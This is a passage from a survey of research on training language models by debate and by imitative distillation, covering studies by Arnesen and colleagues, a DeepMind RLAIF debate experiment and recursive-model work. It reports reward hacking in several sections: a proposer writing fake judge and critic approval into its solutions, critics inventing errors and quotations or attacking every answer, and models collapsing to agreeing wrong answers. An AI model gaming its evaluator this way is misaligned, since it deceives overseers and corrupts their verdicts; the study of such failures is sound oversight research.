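These theorems count judgments in debates between ideal players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need as few judgments as their theory predicts. No published study seems to have compared models trained by imitative distillation and by debate on the same number of human labels. Such a study would also need to record how long each label took, since asking ten subquestions and writing an answer is much more work than naming a winner.

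## What happened when language models were trained to debate

By 2024, language models could argue well enough for researchers to test debate with text instead of pixels. An earlier attempt to train debaters had not clearly made the judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, using multiple-choice questions about short stories.

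### Assigned sides and a hidden story

Only the debaters could read the story. The researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each debater spoke twice, and the judge saw only their speeches, including any passages they quoted.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained on preferences. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, the debate continued from each, and the judge's final confidence showed which speech had worked better. Training then made that speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, even though half the advocates were defending a wrong answer.

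After this training, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions from across the run, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for improving it. The researchers also trained a *consultant*, a single model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. It too became more persuasive, but the judge became no better at telling when it was right.

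There is little sign that the debaters won by exposing each other's lies. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. Its verdicts were equally accurate when each debater had only one turn and could not reply. The use of evidence changed most. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Competition seems to have helped here mainly by making the debaters show the judge more of the text.

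The researchers chose the sides, so this experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model give better answers. Testing that would require the proposer to choose its own answer, as it does in the 2018 proposal.

### A model that outgrows its judge

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team published an experiment with this design in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights the team kept fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the test questions itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

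The team compared three sources of reward. In the first, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the second, debate, a critic wrote a response to the solution, and the judge read both. In the third, a program compared the final answer with the known one. This verifiable reward gave an approximate upper limit on how well the other two could perform. The other runs used the known answers only to measure progress.

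The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the fraction of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Six accepting votes therefore gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles under different instructions and could reason privately before it wrote anything the judge would see.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new questions |
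|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The team considers it more important that accuracy with debate stayed close to its peak as training went on, whereas accuracy with the judge alone fell from its peak even though the reward kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

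### How the judge lost track of the truth

The team measured judge hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. It is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are no better than guesses. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP counts the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

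MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An example with invented numbers shows why MCC is a clearer warning than the reward. Suppose 70 out of every 100 solutions are correct throughout training. At first the judge accepts 65 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones. Later, when the proposer has learned to sound convincing, the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.96, though the mathematics has not improved. The number of solutions the judge gets right has fallen only from 85 to 72, but MCC has dropped from 0.63 to 0.20 because the judge now rejects hardly anything.

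With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily during training. The proposer had learned to write the verdict into its solution, adding remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and declared some questions faulty. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

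In one of the published examples, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile. It had assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so if *k* older letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9. Adding these up over all 128 sets gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer also wrote that the critic couldn't find any flaws and that the judge liked the logic, although no critic had taken part. The judge accepted the answer.

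Debate kept MCC stable for much longer. Late in training, the debate proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a question faulty, but it didn't impersonate the judge.

Tricks like these transfer easily from one question to another. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, training on known answers generalized much less well to new questions, while training to please the judge suffered less. The team suggests that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could make its verdicts unreliable on many others.

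The team also tried two remedies that need no critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking in the end.

### The critic needs a word limit

A critic can also hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured long text. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy developed similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The team believes that with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players.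 But a critic limited to 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake.

The default instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it lost reward with every vote for the proposer. Critics told only to find the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

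Some of the critics' attacks were useful. In one debate, the proposer's answer depended on an equation having three positive solutions. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one solution, and the judge rejected the answer. Others were nitpicks, such as complaints that a question didn't specify whether it meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

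The critic's reward stopped rising early, so the team checked whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer and trained the critic with the known answers. The critic learned well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic's mathematical ability was therefore not the only obstacle. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

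Reward also overrode the proposer's instructions to deceive. The team told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than an ordinary proposer's, but training raised it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This also happened when the proposer trained with the judge alone, so the critic was not solely responsible. A critic told to mislead did not improve in the same way. Against a weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, and the judge kept believing it. The team calls this a fairly mild test because the deception came from a prompt, not from earlier training.

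### A third turn for a weaker judge

To test a less capable supervisor, the team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve problems itself. With no critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With all three turns, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with two. The normal judge gained nothing from the third turn.

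Even so, the extra turn did not produce honest arguments. The critic facing the weakened judge made up quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. In the third turn, the proposer replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The debate improved the solutions and the verdicts even though both sides argued badly, so it is hard to explain the gain by saying that honest arguments win.

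### What debate cost, and how sure the result is

Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and about half of each batch trained the model to criticise rather than to solve problems. Learning one role may also have interfered with learning the other. Separate models would avoid that but double the memory needed.

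The extra effort did not lead to the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about. The team checked for it by matching proposers and critics from points 5% of the training run apart. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%, and neither showed a clear cycle. Because the matched versions were so close together, the team might have missed a very slow cycle.

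The two-point gain in peak accuracy is the least certain of the main results. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warned that this figure is overconfident. The model attempted the same questions more than once, and attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together, so the data contain less independent evidence than the calculation assumes. The ceiling comes from a single run, and if it were really 75.9%, the lower end of the team's estimate, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap instead of 45%.

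### A critic that attacked everything

A concurrent experiment with a similar design had less reassuring results. Its critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses this experiment as the closest comparison. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and worked on the harder questions in the MATH dataset. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same model as the debaters in others. The critic spoke once in the short version of the game. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

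The share of correct proposals rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate scored between training on the verifiable reward and training a proposer with the judge alone. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well. But in the longer game, the weaker judge began to reject correct proposals after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every proposal incomplete and inadequate in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. These tactics also worked on the stronger judge, but more slowly.

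Proposals could improve while the judge was rejecting good ones because, in this kind of training, the proposer learns from the difference between its attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones. If 90% of proposals are correct, the judge reaches the right verdict less than a fifth of the time, yet a correct proposal is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one. A judge that rejects too much can therefore still train the proposer, as long as it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Its verdicts would be almost useless, however, to a developer who needs to rely on them.

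The plotted runs come from a single random seed, so they can't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The researchers also refined the instructions for debate more than those for the proposer alone, and they advise against reading much into the comparison.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their results. In the Qwen experiment, the model already solved most of the MATH questions at the start of training, and the stronger judge could grade solutions almost perfectly. The debaters could write at most 768 tokens at a time. The DeepMind team suspects this limit was meant to weaken the model so that it had something left to learn. The DeepMind experiment used harder questions and more capable models, and it updated all the model's parameters in training.

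The DeepMind team emphasises the difficulty of the questions. The length of the critiques may matter just as much, since DeepMind's critic dominated the game when there was no limit on length. Both experiments indicate that a critic rewarded only when the judge says no will learn to get that verdict by any means the rules allow.

### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to predict their effects by selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model judged the results. Instead of updating the debaters, the researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew *n* attempts at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If an attempt ranks *k*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of keeping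 it is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if a solution is picked at random. The researchers can strengthen the proposer or the critic separately by raising *n* for that side. This is harder to do cleanly with self-play, because one model plays both sides.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also raised accuracy on visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the group gave a lone proposer the same number of extra tokens for thinking. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs.

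Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using a critic that just followed its instructions. This result matters for the case for self-play, which assumes that a stronger opponent keeps the proposer honest. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, critics that the team didn't train did no better than having no critic.

Both findings could be true. Choosing the best of ten solutions may not give the proposer enough practice to find ways around a fixed critic, whereas thousands of training updates may. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and then uses on all the others, as DeepMind's proposer did when it impersonated the judge. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic might become useful only once the proposer has started to exploit an untrained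 one, and calls its result inconclusive. Its main analysis covers 28 questions, which cost about $500 each in debater calls.

To save money, the group also turned off the debaters' private reasoning, which probably weakened the critics. A critic would claim several flaws and retract them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### A protocol with a guarantee, on small models

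In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the version of debate in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. They used stories from the same collection as Arnesen and colleagues. Both roles began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a stronger commercial model decided whether the final subclaims were true. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to those decisions, and used reinforcement learning to train the prover to find subclaims where the estimator was wrong.

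Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had the same trouble, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

Guan and Hou match these failures to the assumptions of the theory:

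| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | They varied widely and did not reliably improve |
| Small changes to the subclaims barely affect the main claim | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player finds a good reply to the other | The prover hardly changed |
| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to the truth |

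In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the second subclaim had little to do with the first, and the estimator's outputs stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium, and they think the mismatch is more than a matter of scale. They are right about the guarantee, but their experiment is weak evidence that the problem goes beyond scale. A prover that barely changes during training has not settled on a bad strategy, so its behaviour is little evidence of what the protocol rewards. They also acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and a lack of training in how to split a claim probably contributed. They didn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments, as it was designed to, and they don't think their results refute the theory. They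 do show that a model needs to be able to split up a claim sensibly before this kind of debate can teach it anything.

### When a critic helps the judge

Whether debate can train a good proposer depends partly on whether the critic helps the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without any training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed answers and argued for them, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. A second copy of the stronger model could then join as a critic and was free to agree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

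The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores on correct and on wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
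| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the other two pairings, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

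The critic helped in the three pairings where it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Checking an answer was easier than producing one for the debaters in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain the difference. The judges in the two pairings without a gain also stopped checking once a critic appeared, and summarised the disagreement as if they were reporting what witnesses had said.

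Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a passive judge, because they had only five pairings and both problems occurred in the same two. DeepMind's experiment with known answers suggests that the judge alone can be an obstacle, since the critic learned to recognise correct solutions but struggled to convince the judge.

Where the critic helped, it was mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for it. The harsh critic had the opposite effect on the Llama judge. The difference may be that Elasky's critics could agree with the proposer without penalty and had not been trained to win.

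Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts. This is compatible with DeepMind's finding that a third turn helped a weakened judge. DeepMind's debaters were trained to persuade the judge, and a reply is more useful against a critic that has learned to bluff.

### People and models as judges

The people who judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 became more accurate, but Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain among weaker models. The figures below come from models that were not told what to believe.

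| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. When the researchers gave half the judges a false general belief and half a true one, debate helped some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. No model gained significantly both with and without these assigned beliefs.

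These results show that a debate can help one kind of judge and harm another, even when the debaters and topics are the same. They don't prove that people are better judges. Before the debate, the human participants were right less than half the time, while most of the models were above 84%, probably because the facts were in their training data. The people therefore had much more to learn from a good argument, and several of the models were still more accurate than the people afterwards.

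Groups of models also had a weakness that would matter if developers used a panel as the judge. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of discussions, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of different models, the right answer did better than the wrong one. People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Across the human debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments were correct after the debate, compared with 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

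We therefore can't infer from an experiment with mathematics and a model judge how well people would resist being misled by trained debaters. The DeepMind judge favoured long critiques and believed remarks written in its own name. A lawyer who read "The judge is convinced" in a solution would more likely become suspicious. But she might be persuaded by a flattering argument, or by one that fits what she already believes, and a word limit wouldn't protect her from either. The 150-word limit worked for Flash Lite, but nobody knows what the corresponding limit for a person would be.

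Mathematics also lets the judge check arguments for itself. Flash Lite could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, and it could try a calculation to test a debater's argument. No calculation settles how to weigh cost against convenience in a public transit plan, and the DeepMind team expects persuasive but empty arguments to be harder to detect on questions like that. The team also points out that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person supervising a much stronger AI might make different kinds of mistakes. The experiment more closely resembles a future in which each generation of models judges the next.

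In practice, a model trained on a sample of human verdicts would have to replace the human judge, and the debaters would then learn to exploit both the model's own errors and the human errors it had copied. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this arrangement, because their judge was trained on human verdicts. They also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Its assessments of the debaters' relative strength had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. The debaters had evidently learned something more general than how to persuade one judge, but because GPT-4o is also a language model, the result does not show that what they learned would work on people.

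## What training on assisted answers has shown

In the fullest test of imitative distillation, Christiano and colleagues (2018) ran the whole loop, including a model trained to imitate the human, on five kinds of puzzle. A small model read a set of facts, such as the links on a map of 64 points, and answered questions about them. A hand-written program took the human's place.

| Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
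|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle? | Ask about half the repetitions, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to the tree containing a given point? | Find another point on the way to the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
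| How far is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What is the total of all values that match a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn these puzzles. In the amplification runs, the program demonstrated its method between 6,000 and 24,000 times, and the stand-in that learned from those demonstrations carried out the method the rest of the time. M learned all five puzzles in almost as few training steps as with supervised learning. Each question took about twice as much computation, because M and the stand-in first had to work out the answer that M would copy.

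M never trained on an answer key for the hard questions, though the program did receive correct facts at the bottom of the tree, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. Raising the difficulty didn't require an answer key either, because the puzzles grew whenever M matched at least 85% of the answers it was copying. When the replies to its subquestions contradicted each other, the program answered "?". The researchers excluded those cases from the 85%, since M could predict a "?" without having learned the puzzle.

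Errors grew towards the top of the tree. M was always a little less accurate than the team it copied, and the team was a little less accurate on each layer than M was on the layer below, because it needed several correct replies at once. If M gets 0.1% of the easiest shuffle questions wrong, and each higher layer needs two correct replies and adds another 0.1% of errors from copying, the error rate rises over the puzzle's five layers from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. Repeating the loop helps limit these errors, because any improvement low in the tree also corrects the answers that M copies higher up.

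So a model can learn a task even when success is defined only by how someone splits the questions. But each of these puzzles has one right answer and an exact procedure for finding it. The program never misread a reply or had to weigh cost against convenience, as a person comparing transit plans would. The results don't show whether people can split real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier methods people would use, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

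### Joining the answers to smaller questions

In the 2018 loop, M copied final answers and the human predictor copied how the human split questions. Recent work has mostly trained a language model to copy one or the other.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained models on final answers for 8 to 12 rounds. They began with small models that could solve easy problems. In each round, a model solved the pieces of larger problems, a fixed rule combined its answers, and the model was then trained to give the combined answer directly. The tasks were to find a route through connected rooms, add two numbers, and find the longest run of a single symbol in a string.

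Over these rounds, the mazes grew from one room to 13, and the numbers to be added grew from at most 7 digits to 23. The models became reliable on problems much larger than those they started with. A model that instead trained on its own attempts at whole problems made little or no progress on mazes and addition, so the gains depended on splitting the problems.

A model's final accuracy depended on its accuracy before training. One that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms after training, while one that initially solved 79.9% of single rooms averaged 19.4%. If mistakes in different rooms were independent, using the starting models to solve each room and joining the routes would have solved about 96% and 25% of the mazes. The trained models could answer in one step, but by this rough estimate they were less accurate than the procedure they had copied.

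The rule for joining replies could also produce a wrong answer from correct replies. To add 1160 and 2245, it added 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then wrote the results side by side as 33105. The correct sum is 3405. Models trained on such labels improved at first and then got worse. Discarding every sum with a carry across the join restored progress, and the models even learned to solve sums of the discarded kind. Shin and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from carries elsewhere in the numbers.

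Discarding bad labels didn't fix the problem in the longest-run task. The longest run in 01111 is four 1s and the longest in 11200 is two, so the rule gives four for the joined string, 0111111200, which contains a run of six. Discarding strings like this one left the models with no examples of runs that cross the join. Their overall accuracy was high, but it was almost zero on runs at least three symbols longer than any in the two halves. M would copy the same kind of mistake from a lawyer who asked about each volume separately and so missed the combined effect of the transfer and insolvency clauses.

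Shin and colleagues then tested more realistic tasks, in which models wrote chains of text-processing commands and answered questions such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. Combining answers to the parts again worked better than attempting the whole problem at once. The benefit extended to chains longer than any in training, but it was smaller for commands missing from the training chains. No human, or model trained to stand in for one, took part in any of these experiments, and the researchers specified how to split each problem.

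### Asking more copies the same question

An assisted human can also give all her copies the same question and take the most common answer. Training a model on a group's answers can work well for a single round. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports training a small Qwen model on solutions from 50 slightly altered copies of itself. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model scored 58.8%, the group 76.4% and the trained model 74.9%. A larger model kept a smaller share of its group's gain. Its score rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, while its group scored 87.1%. The method relied on known answers to pick out hard questions.

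Repeating the process without known answers is riskier. Suppose a question has two possible answers and M is right 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent attempts is then right about 75% of the time. If M learns to match that, the next majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But if M starts at 40%, the first vote is right about 25% of the time and the second about 3%.

Most recent work on repeated voting uses reinforcement learning, not imitation. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the model towards its own most likely answer, whether or not it is right. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), accuracy can improve at first and then collapse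 as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, after 846 training steps, answered "0" to science questions regardless of what the question was. In one example, its working reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still "0". Because all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward. Imitative distillation has the same weakness when the human passes every question along unchanged.

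One remedy, from *Co-rewarding* (2025), also uses rephrased versions of each question. It remained stable in tests where plain majority voting declined sharply. But the survey cautions that such safeguards still take their reward from the model's own answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls it an open question when training without labels works.

A reliable checker prevents training from rewarding wrong answers, but the model may still run out of things to learn. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write short programs that transform text, and after each round trained it on the programs that an exact checker had confirmed. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. In one series of rounds, the share of easier tasks solved rose by 6.4 percentage points and then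 by 2.3, while the share of harder tasks solved rose by 3.2 and then by 3.9.

With 64 attempts per task, however, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four repetitions of the experiment. Training had made the model write correct programs more often, but had not widened the range of tasks it could solve. Strozzi considers four repetitions only indicative. The result fits the maze and addition experiments, where models improved by joining answers to smaller problems but gained little from attempting the whole problem. This training loop involved no human and did not split tasks into smaller ones. It also depended on a checker, which imitative distillation is meant to do without.

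### Does another round help?

Other studies give the teacher extra information. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the model that sees an earlier attempt and whether it was right, then revises it. The student learns to produce the better answer without that help. Progress on mathematics stopped while the teacher stayed the same, and resumed when the improved student became the new teacher. This supports the step in imitative distillation where the improved M replaces the old assistant, although the revisions relied on knowing which attempts were right.

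Further rounds can also make a model worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) describes two methods for training agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) in which the teacher sees information available only during training. Both collapsed over successive cycles in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. A modified version kept improving for three cycles, far fewer than the 12 rounds of the maze experiment.

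Even within a single training run, gains may not last. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that one form of self-distillation averaged 64.1% on three mathematics contests, about two points better than continued reinforcement learning, but then declined quickly. *LoOPSD* (2026) proposes a way to decide when to stop. Its teacher is the same model with some layers run more than once, and the cycle ends when repeating layers no longer improves results on a separate set of questions. Developers couldn't run this test on questions whose answers people can't check.

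### Copying the way a question is split

A model can learn to keep splitting questions when it is used, instead of learning only final answers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text in a programming environment outside the model. The model at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to examine parts of the text and can call a language model on each part, and those calls can make further calls. For the contract archive, it could write a loop that sends each section to a separate copy and collects the replies.

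The researchers first tried this with existing models, giving them instructions but no special training. The scores below come from OOLONG, which has 50 tasks that depend on nearly every entry in a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 tasks that depend on nearly every pair of entries.

| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
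| Code but no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

More levels helped GPT-5, especially on pairs, but on OOLONG Qwen3-Coder did worse with them than when it read the text directly. Qwen3-Coder made many more mistakes in its code, and the failed calls led to wrong answers at the levels above. With so few tasks, small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5 also sent its subquestions to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so its tree wasn't made up of copies of one model.

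To train a model for this role, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 attempts by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder at 750 long-text tasks. They dropped attempts that scored zero or took only one turn, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the rest. Qwen3-8B was trained to copy only the top-level decisions about what code to write and what to ask, because answering a small subquestion takes no special skill. Its scores on four tests from other domains were a median of 28.3% higher than before this training, and it ran more than three times as fast.

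This is the same job the human predictor had in 2018, except that a larger model takes the place of the human. The study needed known scores to choose which attempts to keep, and it didn't train a model to give the resulting answers in one step.

### Training on invented tasks

In a follow-up study, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) took the examples of splitting from invented tasks. For each of eight benchmarks, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 sample tasks that were not in the test. Claude wrote a strategy for splitting them, then invented tasks with different content that the same strategy would solve. A recursive model worked through the invented tasks with the strategy as a hint, and the researchers kept 8,015 records of its top-level decisions. For three benchmarks, the subquestions came with correct answers prepared in advance,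 so no model had to work them out.

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved its average score from 46.1 to 58.5 after training on these records and a smaller set of answers to subquestions for one benchmark. It called copies of itself in 97.4% of its attempts, up from 43.2%. Reinforcement learning on the invented tasks, without the hints, raised the average only to 52.9, although it did better than training on the records on four of the eight benchmarks. Only the records contained Claude's strategies, so this isn't a clean comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. The invented tasks also matched the kinds of task in the test.

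The researchers then tested whether the model could learn to hand work to another copy of its whole system. They chose 87 tasks that the trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time, and linked them in chains of four. A correct answer unlocked the next task, and the model had two attempts at each. In the hand-off strategy, the model solved the first task and passed the rest of the chain to a fresh copy. The table shows the share of 2,000 chains solved completely.

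| | Original Qwen model | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to hand off | 19.3% | 55.2% |
| Hint to hand off | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| Training on invented hand-offs | 9.9% | 77.5% |

The hint alone lowered RLM-27B's score, but training raised it well above the starting point. Some losses remained, since a model that solved each of the four tasks 97.5% of the time, independently, would complete about 90% of the chains even with one attempt per task. The original Qwen model got worse with training on hand-offs. It solved these tasks only 57.7% of the time, and passing work to a fresh copy helps little if that copy often can't do it.

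### Whose way of splitting?

No person split the questions during training in any of these experiments. A program did it in 2018, Shin and colleagues supplied fixed methods, and the recursive models learned from another model's choices or strategies. *Recursive Language Models* reports one test of how much guidance matters, using LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of connected parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with explicit hints on how to split them.

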